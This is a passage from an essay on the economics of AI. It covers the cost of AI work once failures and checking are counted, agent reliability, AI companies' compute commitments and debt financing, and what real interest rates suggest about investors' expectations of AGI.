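Dividing by the success rate accounts for repeated attempts. A model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, and one that succeeds a fifth of the time needs five. Suppose an attempt costs $5, checking it costs $20, and a person would do the job for $100. Each accepted result costs $50 at a 50% success rate. At 20% it costs $125, so hiring the person would cost less.

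Compute is only a fifth of the cost in this example, so making it cheaper helps less than you might expect. The table starts from the 20% success rate:

| Change | Cost per accepted result |
|---|---|
| None | $125 |
| Compute costs half as much | $112.50 |
| Compute is free | $100 |
| Checking costs half as much | $75 |
| The success rate doubles to 40% | $62.50 |

Even free compute would only bring the AI level with the person.

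The formula assumes that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. Suppose instead that a model always succeeds at half of an employer's jobs and always fails at the rest. Retrying is then pointless, so the employer should try the model once on each job and give the failed jobs to a person. That costs $25 + 0.5 × $100 = $75 per job on average, not $50.

Checkers also miss some mistakes. If 2% of accepted tax returns contain one that costs $1,000, that adds an average of $20 to the cost of each accepted return. A fair comparison has to include the same costs for people, who also make mistakes and whose work employers often check.

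### Consistency on easy questions

In November 2026, Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of how consistently models answer questions that people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept 136 questions that at least one AI model had got wrong and at least three out of four people had got right, and wrote three close variants of each. Eighteen models then answered all 544 questions six times, without tools.

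The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. Its score fell to 92.4% when credit for a question required 16 correct answers, four each for the question and its three variants. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% to 63.0%.

Sixteen correct answers out of 16 is a strict standard. People answered 90.8% of the 136 original questions correctly, and if their mistakes were independent, they would get all 16 right only about 21% of the time. So the exam does not show that the best models are less reliable than people.

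It is better evidence about retries. On average, roughly half of the models' shortfall on the stricter score came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts. Paying for another attempt at those questions would probably not produce a correct answer, so the simple formula makes AI look cheaper than it is.

The mistakes were also hard to spot. In about 40% of the failed cases, the answer was nearly right, for example a count that was off by one. Kelly and colleagues used an AI judge to label the answers, and it found expressions of doubt in only 7% of the failed cases for OpenAI's models, 14% for Google's and 39% for Anthropic's. A checker who looked only at answers containing doubt would miss most of the errors.

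More compute can make AI more reliable, but only for some kinds of work. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did more reasoning, its score on the strict standard rose from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision. A shop that wants AI to count its stock from photographs can't fix the errors by paying for more reasoning.

### What success has cost on hard problems

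In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 provided a well-known example of AI that could do a task but cost more than a person. The task was ARC-AGI, a benchmark of puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reports that o3 solved 75.7% of the puzzles at $26 per puzzle attempted, using six samples for each. With 1,024 samples, it solved 87.5% at $4,560 per puzzle attempted. People would do the puzzles for about $5 each. The larger run cost over $38,000 for each additional puzzle it solved. The o3 costs are estimates, which ARC Prize revised as OpenAI published prices for related models.

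Costs on later versions of the benchmark vary widely. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning entry in the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry a year later scored 91%, using open-source software that can run offline.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, is still expensive for AI to play. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9% at a cost of $18,817, or roughly $350 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $18 for each game they completed.

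On ARC Prize's standard setup, GPT-6 Astra cost the most with its reasoning turned off, the setting that looks cheapest. It cost $49,791 and scored 35.2%, compared with $26,098 and 62.7% at the highest reasoning setting. Its 99.9% score came from a different setup, which let it keep its earlier reasoning between moves.

Research calculations are much cheaper. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The agents could search the web and write programs, and each tried every problem once. The last column of the table adds an invented $100 per answer for a physicist to spend an hour checking it.

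| Model | Solved | Compute per problem | Compute per correct answer | With a $100 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | $2.33 | $2.37 | $104 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | $4.81 | $5.23 | $114 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | $1.90 | $2.79 | $150 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | $0.75 | $1.39 | $187 |
| GLM 5.3 (at list price) | 21 | $6.23 | $14.84 | $253 |

DeepSeek's model has the lowest compute cost per correct answer, but with the check included, its answers cost almost 80% more than GPT-6 Astra's.

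An hour may be too little time to check a result. Chandra and colleagues graded GPT-6 Astra's answers against the experts' own solutions, and still marked several wrong before discovering that the experts had made the errors. A new research problem has no existing solution to compare against, and checking a result could take as long as deriving it. Someone also has to choose the problem and state it precisely, which current agents do badly in the researchers' experience. An agent that does a calculation for $2 should therefore let one physicist do far more calculations, but it can't do the physicist's whole job at that price.

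When most attempts fail, the cost of a successful attempt greatly understates the cost of getting a solution. Epoch AI has a set of 68 unsolved mathematics problems posed by Paul Erdős, and GPT-6 Astra at first solved two of them, as MindStudio noted. Those two solutions cost $218 and $247. With further attempts the model solved five in all, but compute cost a total of over $220,000, or over $44,000 per solution.

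Ordinary office work seems to lie in between. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra met every requirement on 31% of its attempts at tasks with professional documents, and scored 69% on a test of business workflows. If each attempt cost $5 and each check $20, an accepted result would cost $81 at a 31% success rate and $36 at 69%, including the failed attempts.

### Whether longer jobs cost more per hour

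METR's measurements show models completing longer and longer programming tasks. In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord asked, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, whether the cost per hour of work was rising too. An hour here means work that would take a person an hour, so an agent that costs $30 to run on a two-hour task costs $15 an hour.

Ord took his figures from a METR chart of the longest task that each model could complete half the time on a given budget. A human programmer cost $120 an hour. The models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour at the task lengths where they were cheapest, but the rate rose steeply near the longest tasks they could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its limit of an hour and a half, where it failed half the time.

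Models that could handle longer tasks tended to cost more per hour. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, in which case practical use would fall further behind METR's trend.

Ord himself suspected that the OpenAI figures were several times too high, because METR had estimated them from the price of an older model. His method also exaggerates costs, because a bigger budget raises a model's measured limit partly by letting it finish a few tasks much longer than that limit. His calculation in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by an hour and a half.

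METR's data on individual runs suggest a much lower cost. For models released up to early 2026, successful runs near the limit of each model's ability typically cost about 3% of what a person would charge, and the percentage was no higher for newer models. The tasks that models succeed at may be unusually cheap for their length. Even so, the individual runs are better evidence than the chart, and they make it unlikely that the cost of compute keeps AI from doing programming work.

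Failure may be a bigger problem for long jobs. *Agent Economics* (Stakenborg, 2026) builds a simple model on Ord's earlier idea that an agent's reliability has a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of its one-hour tasks, a quarter of its two-hour tasks and an eighth of its three-hour tasks. The cost per success therefore grows exponentially with the length of the task, while a person's pay grows only in proportion to it.

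Let *a* be the cost of an agent's attempt per hour of work, *w* a person's hourly wage and *h* the half-life. Leaving out checking, the agent is cheaper for tasks of length *t* when

a × 2^(t/h) < w, or t < h × log₂(w/a)

If each attempt costs an eighth of the wage for the task, the agent is cheaper on tasks up to three half-lives long, or three hours if its half-life is one hour. Halving the price of compute raises that limit to four hours, while doubling the half-life instead raises it to six. Stakenborg also concludes that price cuts matter much less than reliability, and published a revised version of the analysis after comments from Ord.

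The model overestimates the cost of jobs that an employer can divide up. If the agent does a three-hour job in one go, it needs eight attempts on average, or 24 hours' worth of work. If someone checks each hour's work before the agent continues, each part takes two attempts on average, which makes six hours' worth of work in total. The employer also needs only about six checks instead of eight, each on a smaller piece of work. Dividing up the job is much easier for a computer program made of separate modules than for, say, a legal argument in which the last page can undermine the first.

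### Falling prices and a costly frontier

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen fast. Epoch AI tracked the price per token of matching leading models' scores on six benchmarks between April 2023 and March 2025. It fell by a factor of between nine and 900 a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest falls came in the final year of the data, and Epoch AI was unsure whether they would continue.

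Prices per token don't reflect how many tokens a model needs for a task. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on a set of university-level mathematics problems, and GPT-5.2 needed 5 million for the same score that December. The cost of a correct answer accounts for both tokens and failures. Erol and colleagues report that it fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one mathematics benchmark but only 3.2 on a harder one.

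Prices fall much more slowly if you follow a class of model instead of a fixed score. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that the price halved every 1.1 years in the cheapest class and every 1.55 years in the middle class. These figures don't reflect the fact that the models in each class also improved over time.

The best models have hardly become cheaper. *Higher Performance, Lower Prices* records that GPT-4 once cost $60 per million output tokens, and Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra cost $50 when it came out in September 2026. Customers also use far more tokens than they did in GPT-4's time, because they give models longer tasks. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models.

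So AI can become far cheaper at everything it already does while its newest abilities remain expensive. Suppose the first AI that can do an insurance assessor's job costs $1 million a year, and an assessor costs $100,000. How long employers have to wait depends on how fast the price falls:

| Fall in price | Wait until AI costs less than the assessor |
|---|---|
| 10-fold a year | 1 year |
| 3.2-fold a year | 2 years |
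| Half every 1.1 years | 3.7 years |

For the owner of a server that lasts six years, a delay of nearly four years is much worse than a delay of one. But a high price at the frontier only delays revenue, and the payoff depends more on how quickly the price of that ability falls afterwards. A very fast fall could also hurt investors, because competition may keep cutting the price after AI has become cheaper than the assessor.

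### What would settle the question

None of these tests measures what an employer pays for a finished piece of work. An independent auditor could measure this for one occupation at a time. For example, the auditor could randomly assign 1,000 insurance claims to AI or human assessors, then record the cost of compute, the staff time spent on instructions and checks, the work that had to be redone, and any errors found within a year. Dividing each group's total cost by the number of assessments the insurer accepted would give the cost per accepted assessment.

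The results would have to be separate for each occupation, because the cost of checking the work varies so much. A programmer can often test code in seconds, while another lawyer may need an hour to check a contract. Many firms that use AI could already work out some of these numbers, but those that have found a way to save money have little reason to tell their rivals.

The breakdown of the cost would matter as much as the total. Suppose an accepted claim costs $60 with AI and $40 with a person. If $50 of the $60 is compute, falling prices will probably make the AI cheaper within a year or two. If the $50 is staff time spent checking the AI's work, the insurer will need a more reliable model or a cheaper way to check.

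## How long a delay lenders and shareholders can bear

A company that has already bought servers can't wait for customers as easily as an insurer can wait for a more reliable model, because the servers keep ageing and the company still has to repay its lenders. It can therefore go bankrupt if customers come too late, even if it was right about AGI.

### What a late start costs

Suppose a company spends $100 on equipment that lasts five years and earns $30 a year after running costs. At a 10% discount rate, the equipment is worth

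30/1.1 + 30/1.1² + 30/1.1³ + 30/1.1⁴ + 30/1.1⁵ ≈ $114

If customers come a year late, the company loses the first payment and the equipment is worth about $86. If they come two years late, it is worth about $62. The company cannot make up the lost years later, because the equipment is out of date by the sixth year even if no one has used it. The company's $14 margin covers a delay of only about six months.

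An asset that lasts longer loses much less of its value when customers come late. A power line that costs $100 and earns just over $12 a year for 30 years is also worth $114. It is worth $103 if customers come a year late, and $93 if they come two years late.

Debt makes a delay more dangerous. Suppose the company pays only $20 for the equipment itself and borrows the other $80 at 8%, which it repays at $20 a year for five years. The table compares it with a company that pays the full $100 in cash, without discounting:

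| Customers arrive | Cash buyer's gain | Borrower's gain | Cash the borrower must find before any income |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | $50 | $30 | $0 |
| One year late | $20 | $0 | $20 |
| Two years late | −$10 | −$30 | $40 |

The borrower earns far more on its own $20 if all goes well, but a one-year delay could ruin it if it has no cash left. After that year it would owe $86, and the equipment would be worth $95 to a lender who was sure that customers were about to arrive, so that lender should agree to wait. After two years without payments, the debt would be $93 and the equipment would be worth only $75, so even an optimistic lender would expect a loss.

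### Amodei on buying compute too soon

Dario Amodei described a much larger version of this problem to Dwarkesh Patel on 13 February 2026. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic's spending plans were cautious compared with the hyperscalers', and Patel asked why. Amodei expected a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI that matches Nobel Prize winners, within about one to three years.

According to the transcript on Patel's website, Amodei was much less sure how soon the revenue would follow. He thought trillions of dollars might take one or two years to start coming in, and five at the very most. Even if AI discovered a cure for every disease, companies would still have to manufacture the drugs and regulators would have to approve them.

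He then explained what this meant for Anthropic:

1. Its revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026.
2. At that pace, revenue would reach $100 billion a year by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027.
3. Data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so Anthropic had to decide early how much compute it would want in late 2027.
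4. It could order $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, or $5 trillion in total.
5. If revenue then came to only $800 billion a year, nothing could save the company.

If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would be $250 billion at the end of 2027, a quarter of the yearly bill.

The $800 billion example exaggerates how easily a company would fail, because the company in it spends all its expected revenue on compute and leaves itself no margin. Later in the interview, Amodei gave an example of a healthy AI company that spends $100 billion on compute and has $150 billion of revenue. At that ratio, a company expecting $1 trillion of revenue would order $667 billion of compute, and $800 billion of revenue would still cover it. With a full year's delay, however, revenue would be only $100 billion when the $667 billion bill arrived.

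Patel objected that a country of geniuses would be worth $5 trillion even if other companies were slow to hire the geniuses, because they could start their own companies or work on AI research. Amodei asked whether $1 trillion of compute a year would achieve much more than $300 billion. Patel said it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion, and Amodei replied that the competitor might go bankrupt first. Patel's point is a good one if AI greatly speeds up AI research, but an AI company would still need money from customers or investors to pay for next year's compute.

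Anthropic ended up with too little compute. Its annualized third-quarter revenue was $68 billion, compared with about $42 billion if it had grown exactly tenfold a year since January. It therefore had to rent the $5 billion of expensive short-term compute that Rijo reported. Even if Anthropic paid twice the usual price, the mistake cost it $2.5 billion extra. That is small for a company that, according to Nolan, had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Buying too much compute by the same amount could have been fatal in February, when Anthropic was much smaller.

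### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Long contracts make compute cheaper, but Anthropic must keep paying if demand falls. Journalists who read its first prospectus reached different totals for how much it had committed to spend. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) found at least $475 billion in cloud purchases, or as much as $750 billion with chip leases. Tully counted $630 billion in seven contracts. In *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*, Michael Parekh (2026) added up the deals with each partner and got about $800 billion.

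The difference seems to be mostly about leases. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex* (2026) reports that Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started by 30 June. Parekh's list includes $161 billion of leases for Google's chips through the chip company Broadcom. These figures suggest a rough reconstruction, though some items may overlap:

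| Commitment | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud purchases | $475 billion | $475 billion |
| Chip leases through Broadcom | $161 billion | $636 billion |
| Other leases, probably including buildings and power | $160 billion | $796 billion |
| Later deals and other differences | $99 billion | $895 billion |

The second running total is close to Tully's figure, and the third is close to Parekh's. The last is Anthropic's total of $895.4 billion, from the prospectus it amended on 2 November. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a lower figure, which includes $125–150 billion for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic's total probably excludes that item. *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the total leaves out $150–175 billion of possible payments under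 deals without a fixed price.

Some of these promises are much firmer than others. Tully calculated that Anthropic could not cancel about $441 billion, or 70%, of the $630 billion. In the amended prospectus, $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion comes from deals that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions not yet met, which leaves about $682 billion in firmer commitments.

Headline figures can be misleading, as Anthropic's contract with SpaceX shows. According to inter.capital, Anthropic agreed in May to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for three years, up to $45 billion in total. But either company could leave with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic was bound to pay only about $3.75 billion at any time. Forlini reports that later deals raised the possible total to $120.5 billion.

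Anthropic's promises to the three big cloud companies are more binding. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, lists at least $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the compute, but it pays only as the compute is delivered, so if a data centre opens late, the builder goes without the rent.

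Anthropic's customers have promised far less in return. About 80% of its revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and Kahn notes that many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. It is offering discounts to businesses that agree to spend a minimum amount over several years, which would make its revenue steadier.

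### How long Anthropic's money would last

About $69.8 billion of Anthropic's compute commitments falls due in the year to September 2027, which is more than its current revenue would cover. Roughly another $378 billion falls due from then until the end of 2030, an average of $116 billion a year.

Suppose revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year. Anthropic's costs other than compute were about $5 billion in the second quarter, or $20 billion a year. If these stayed the same, it would have $48 billion a year left for compute. Adding the $81 billion from its stock-market listing to the money and credit it had in September gives about $228 billion to cover the shortfall:

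| Yearly revenue from October 2026 | Shortfall in the first year | Yearly shortfall after that | When the money runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $68 billion | $22 billion | $68 billion | Autumn 2030 |
| $34 billion | $56 billion | $102 billion | Mid-2029 |

So Anthropic could probably survive a pause in growth that would ruin the borrower in the first example. Its money could last longer if it cancelled some deals, or run out sooner if it needed more compute than it has already contracted for. Its suppliers would probably start worrying long before the money ran out, and lenders might withdraw the credit counted in this estimate.

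OpenAI has less room for delay. In November 2025, Sam Altman said it had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors it expected to spend about $600 billion on compute through 2030, or roughly $120 billion a year. Even after that cut, if its losses stay at their third-quarter rate, OpenAI needs nearly $44 billion a year from investors or lenders, not counting the cost of further growth.

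### One deal, followed round the circle

The companies that sell compute to Anthropic also help it pay. Amazon is its supplier, investor, customer and competitor all at once. The deal they made in April 2026, as inter.capital describes it, works like this:

1. Amazon invests $5 billion in Anthropic and promises up to $20 billion more if certain milestones are met. It had already invested $8 billion.
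2. Anthropic promises to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years.
3. Amazon builds data centres and fills them with its own Trainium chips.
4. Anthropic pays Amazon for the compute, and Amazon reports the payments as cloud revenue.
5. If Anthropic grows, Amazon's stake becomes more valuable too.

Amazon's new investment of up to $25 billion can cover at most a quarter of Anthropic's $100 billion in payments to Amazon. The rest has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors and lenders. If Anthropic paid Amazon $10 billion a year, the $25 billion would last two and a half years. This circular financing could hide weak demand for that long, which is half the life of a five-year server.

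Amazon also offers Anthropic credit that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute. According to capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the credit ends 30 months after Anthropic's listing, which means May 2029. Forlini puts the possible financing from Anthropic's partners at $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

The revenue is real, since Anthropic uses the compute and its customers pay for the results. But if those customers left, Amazon would lose data-centre revenue just as its stake in Anthropic fell in value. An investor who owned Amazon shares partly for its cloud growth and partly for its stake in Anthropic would be relying on the same customers for both.

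### Who would bear the loss

The loss could fall on very different people, depending on how the builder raised the money:

| Source of money | If customers come too late |
|---|---|
| A hyperscaler's own bonds | The hyperscaler pays bondholders from its older businesses, and its shareholders bear the loss |
| Private credit (loans from investment funds) to a data-centre company | The company's owners lose their money first, then the fund's investors |
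| A lease to an AI company | The AI company pays for compute it doesn't need, or defaults and leaves the data centre's owner to find a new tenant |
| A supplier's investment in its customer | The supplier loses on its investment and its sales together |

Many deals combine several of these. Suppose a hyperscaler wants a $10 billion data centre without borrowing the money itself. An investor puts $1 billion into a new company, called a special purpose vehicle, which borrows the other $9 billion and rents the finished data centre to the hyperscaler. The hyperscaler guarantees that the lenders will get their $9 billion back. If the hyperscaler later leaves and the site sells for $6 billion, the investor loses its $1 billion and the hyperscaler pays the lenders the remaining $3 billion. Without the guarantee, the lenders would lose that $3 billion.

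Outsiders can easily miss such guarantees because they don't appear among the hyperscaler's debts. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It worried that trouble in one part of the financial system was becoming more likely to spread to others.

The Bank of England estimated that the hyperscalers' debts and other commitments, including leases, guarantees and agreements to buy equipment, were just over $4 trillion. Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026) reports that the Bank counts Oracle and SpaceX as hyperscalers along with the four largest. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that the $4 trillion measures what the companies might have to pay, not expected losses, and that they would receive chips,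 buildings and power in return for much of it.

The Bank also expected hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported that the industry, including chipmakers and data-centre operators, was borrowing more than the British government. The Bank thought this borrowing might be pushing up interest rates around the world, so people who own no AI shares may already be paying more for their mortgages because of it.

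Losses can spread quickly through a chain of payment commitments. If Anthropic could not pay Google, Google would still owe its own suppliers for the equipment it had ordered. Investment funds that lost money on AI shares might also have to sell government bonds to repay their loans, which would raise governments' borrowing costs. By late November the Bank had found little sign of such spillovers, and it judged the British financial system resilient.

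### The strain of autumn 2026

According to *AI Capex Arms Race*, Howard Marks observed at the end of 2025 that lenders were offering better terms to keep AI deals going. By November 2026, the Bank of England had found that lenders were charging AI borrowers with weaker credit ratings a larger premium than before.

CoreWeave was the company most visibly hurt. In October its shares fell steeply and the price of insuring its debt against default jumped, according to Ma (2026) in *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?* The war with Iran and higher oil prices had pushed bond yields to their highest level in more than 20 years, and the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates again. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, told employees that the company's signed contracts were more than enough to support its debts. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia owns CoreWeave shares, said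 CoreWeave's borrowing costs were falling.

Dan Greenhaus, a strategist at the investment firm Solus, doubted that CoreWeave's troubles meant the boom was ending, because investors had mistaken many earlier setbacks for the end. But he thought the riskiest projects would struggle to find money if interest rates kept rising. He did not know whether rates had already reached the breaking point or would have to rise another quarter or half a percentage point to reach it.

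A half-point rise in rates has little effect on a project's value. At a discount rate of 10.5%, the equipment in the first example loses $2 of its $114 value, while a one-year delay reduces that value by $27. Higher rates are more dangerous to a company that needs a new loan before its customers arrive, because lenders may refuse to lend at all.

Lower share prices also make it harder to raise money. After a 38% fall like the one Khanna reported for CoreWeave, a company has to sell about 61% more shares to raise the same amount, which leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the business.

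The selling was worse in November. Nasdaq-listed companies lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week, though prices had partly recovered by the 26th. But a fall in share prices does not by itself cancel a data centre, and hyperscalers raised their spending forecasts that autumn.

On 14 October, the research firm Gartner estimated that the owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return, Ma reported. Revenue delayed until 2032 would not count towards that total.

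### When the power comes late

Equipment can also stand idle because the electricity or the building isn't ready. Khanna recalls that in 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, worried that his company could have chips it couldn't power. In its November report, the Bank of England attributed the swings in asset prices partly to uncertainty about how fast companies could build data centres.

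The cost of a delay depends heavily on whether the chips have already arrived. Suppose a $100 data centre consists of $65 of chips that last five years and $35 of buildings and power equipment that last much longer. If the grid connection is a year late and the chips haven't arrived, the delay ties up $35 for an extra year, which costs $3.50 at a 10% cost of capital. If the chips have arrived, they also lose a fifth of their working lives, worth $13, and tie up another $65 for that year.

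Builders should therefore order chips as late as they can. But during a shortage, a company that waits may get no chips at all, so many order early and risk having nowhere to plug them in.

A late data centre hurts its builder most. Under a contract like Anthropic's, the customer doesn't pay until the compute is ready, while the builder has to keep paying its lenders. The customer may benefit from the delay if its sales are growing slowly, because its bills start later, but if they are growing fast, it has to rent expensive compute elsewhere, as Anthropic did. Delays also keep compute scarce, which raises the rent that owners of running data centres can charge.

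### Why hyperscalers can wait longer

Alphabet could withstand a delay that would be disastrous for a company that depends on new loans. Its free cash flow was −$9.1 billion in the third quarter, but only because it spent so much on equipment. Its operations brought in about $43 billion, which is what it would have left each quarter if it could stop buying equipment.

It couldn't stop at once, because it has committed to $924 billion of future purchases. Hyperscalers also have less spare cash than they used to. In early 2026, credit strategists at Bank of America calculated that capex would take 94% of the largest companies' operating cash flow after dividends and share buybacks, and Meta's long-term debt had more than doubled to $58.7 billion, according to *AI Capex Arms Race*.

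Even so, they could survive a long delay. The four largest are spending roughly $550 billion on AI in 2026. If all of that lost value the way the equipment in the first example does, customers arriving a year late would reduce its value by about $150 billion. Alphabet's operations alone bring in more than that in a year. A two-year delay would cost about $290 billion, which shareholders would notice but the companies could absorb between them.

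Borrowers such as CoreWeave have no income from a search engine or online shop to pay their lenders while they wait. Oracle is in between, with an older software business but much weaker finances than Alphabet. Anthropic has a lot of cash but also enormous commitments, and OpenAI depends on investors continuing to cover its losses.

A delay could even help companies that have cash. Suppose the borrower in the first example fails after two years without customers, and a hyperscaler buys its equipment for $50. If customers then arrive, the equipment earns $90 over its last three years, $40 more than the hyperscaler paid for it.

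## What market prices say about investors' expectations

Investors who expect AGI within a few years may buy the same shares as investors who expect only strong sales of programming tools, so a high share price doesn't show that anyone is betting on AGI. Interest rates could be a better test, because AGI would change incomes across the whole economy, not just AI companies' profits.

### The interest-rate argument

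In January 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that real interest rates would be high if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon. The real rate is the interest rate after inflation, so a bond that pays 5% while prices rise by 3% has a real rate of about 2%. Standard economic models connect it to growth like this:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real rate, g is expected growth, and ρ is impatience, or how much people prefer spending now to spending later. The curvature σ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With an impatience of 1% and a curvature of 1, the formula gives:

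| Expected growth per year | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | 3% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 31% |

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save. A nurse who was sure of earning five times as much by 2036 would rather borrow for a bigger house now than save. If most people expected the same, more would want to borrow and fewer to lend, and interest rates would rise until enough people were willing to lend.

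Expecting human extinction would also raise rates. Suppose there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year. Someone who lends $10 has an even chance of being alive to collect, and so would want $20 back, an interest rate of 100%. In the formula, a yearly extinction risk of 2% adds about two points to impatience, and so to the real rate. There is some evidence that individuals behave this way. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. Expecting a disaster that would leave survivors poor would probably lower rates, because people would save to prepare for it.

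Chow and colleagues then compared the theory with actual interest rates. They defined transformative AI as AI that causes either 30% yearly economic growth or human extinction, and used a forecast that gave it a 45% chance of arriving by 2043. Their model predicted a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9% if investors believed that forecast, and 2.8% if nobody expected such AI. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. They concluded that either investors did not expect transformative AI for decades, or the market was wrong and anyone who bet on rising rates could make large profits.

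### Real yields in late 2026

Real rates have risen a lot since then. The US government sells bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so their yield directly measures the real rate. The ten-year real yield was also 1.6% at the end of 2022. It reached 2.63% on 6 November 2026 and 2.92% ten days later (EconoTimes, *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin*, 2026), then 2.95% in early December (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026).

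A yield of 2.95% is almost exactly what the formula gives for ordinary growth of 2%. But a ten-year yield reflects average growth over the decade, weighted by how likely investors think each outcome is. Suppose growth is 2% for five years and AGI might then raise it to 10%:

| Chance that AGI raises growth after five years | Ten-year real yield |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 4.8% |
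| Certain | 7.0% |

A one-in-five chance of an enormous boom would add only 0.7 percentage points to the ten-year yield, which would be hard to distinguish from the effects of other causes. If the formula is right, the yield is good evidence that investors are not *confident* of such a boom by 2031. It is much weaker evidence that they don't see a modest chance of one, and investors who expect AGI in 2040 would hardly affect it.

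The formula also predicts the level of rates poorly. With 2% growth, it would have given a yield of 3.0% at the end of 2022, when the actual yield was 1.6%. Since then, yields have risen by as much as the formula would predict if the chance in the table had gone from zero to nearly 40%.

AI is very unlikely to have caused the entire rise. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) showed that most of the increase in ten-year yields between late February and September was in real rates, so investors were not mainly asking for protection against inflation. But the Federal Reserve was also raising rates, and *U.S., Eurozone Bond Yields Rise Ahead of Inflation, Rates Outlook* (Morningstar, 2026) attributed one November rise in yields to investors expecting another rate increase in December. AI companies' own borrowing may also have added to the rise, as the Bank of England suspected, and it would do so whether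 or not lenders expected AGI.

### Why low rates might not rule out AGI

Even investors who are sure that interest rates are too low may not be able to push them up. They could sell borrowed government bonds and buy them back more cheaply after rates rise. Chow and colleagues calculated that a three-percentage-point rise would cut the value of one fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds by 60%. But until then, the investors must pay the interest on the bonds they borrowed, and if rates take eight years to rise, their clients will probably have withdrawn their money. Economists call such obstacles limits to arbitrage. Investors who expect extinction have even less reason to make the trade, because they would not be alive to collect the profit.

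Many bond buyers may also never have considered how AGI would affect interest rates. Chow and colleagues think markets are better at working out such things than people expect. After American hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, the shares of lithium producers rose 461%, though the government had not revealed that the bombs used lithium. But those traders had to guess one fact about the present, while a trader who forecasts growth in the late 2030s won't find out for years whether the forecast was right.

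Unequal gains are a more serious problem for the argument. If AGI made only a few people rich, everyone else would still want to save. Chow and colleagues reply that the rich few would have most of the money and so would largely determine the interest rate. That reply fails if the rich mostly own shares and leave government bonds to people who gain little from AI. Maresca's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) models unequal gains, with growth rising from 2% to 11% a year while the rate on safe bonds falls to near zero. In Maresca's earlier model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), rates could rise well before the technology arrived.

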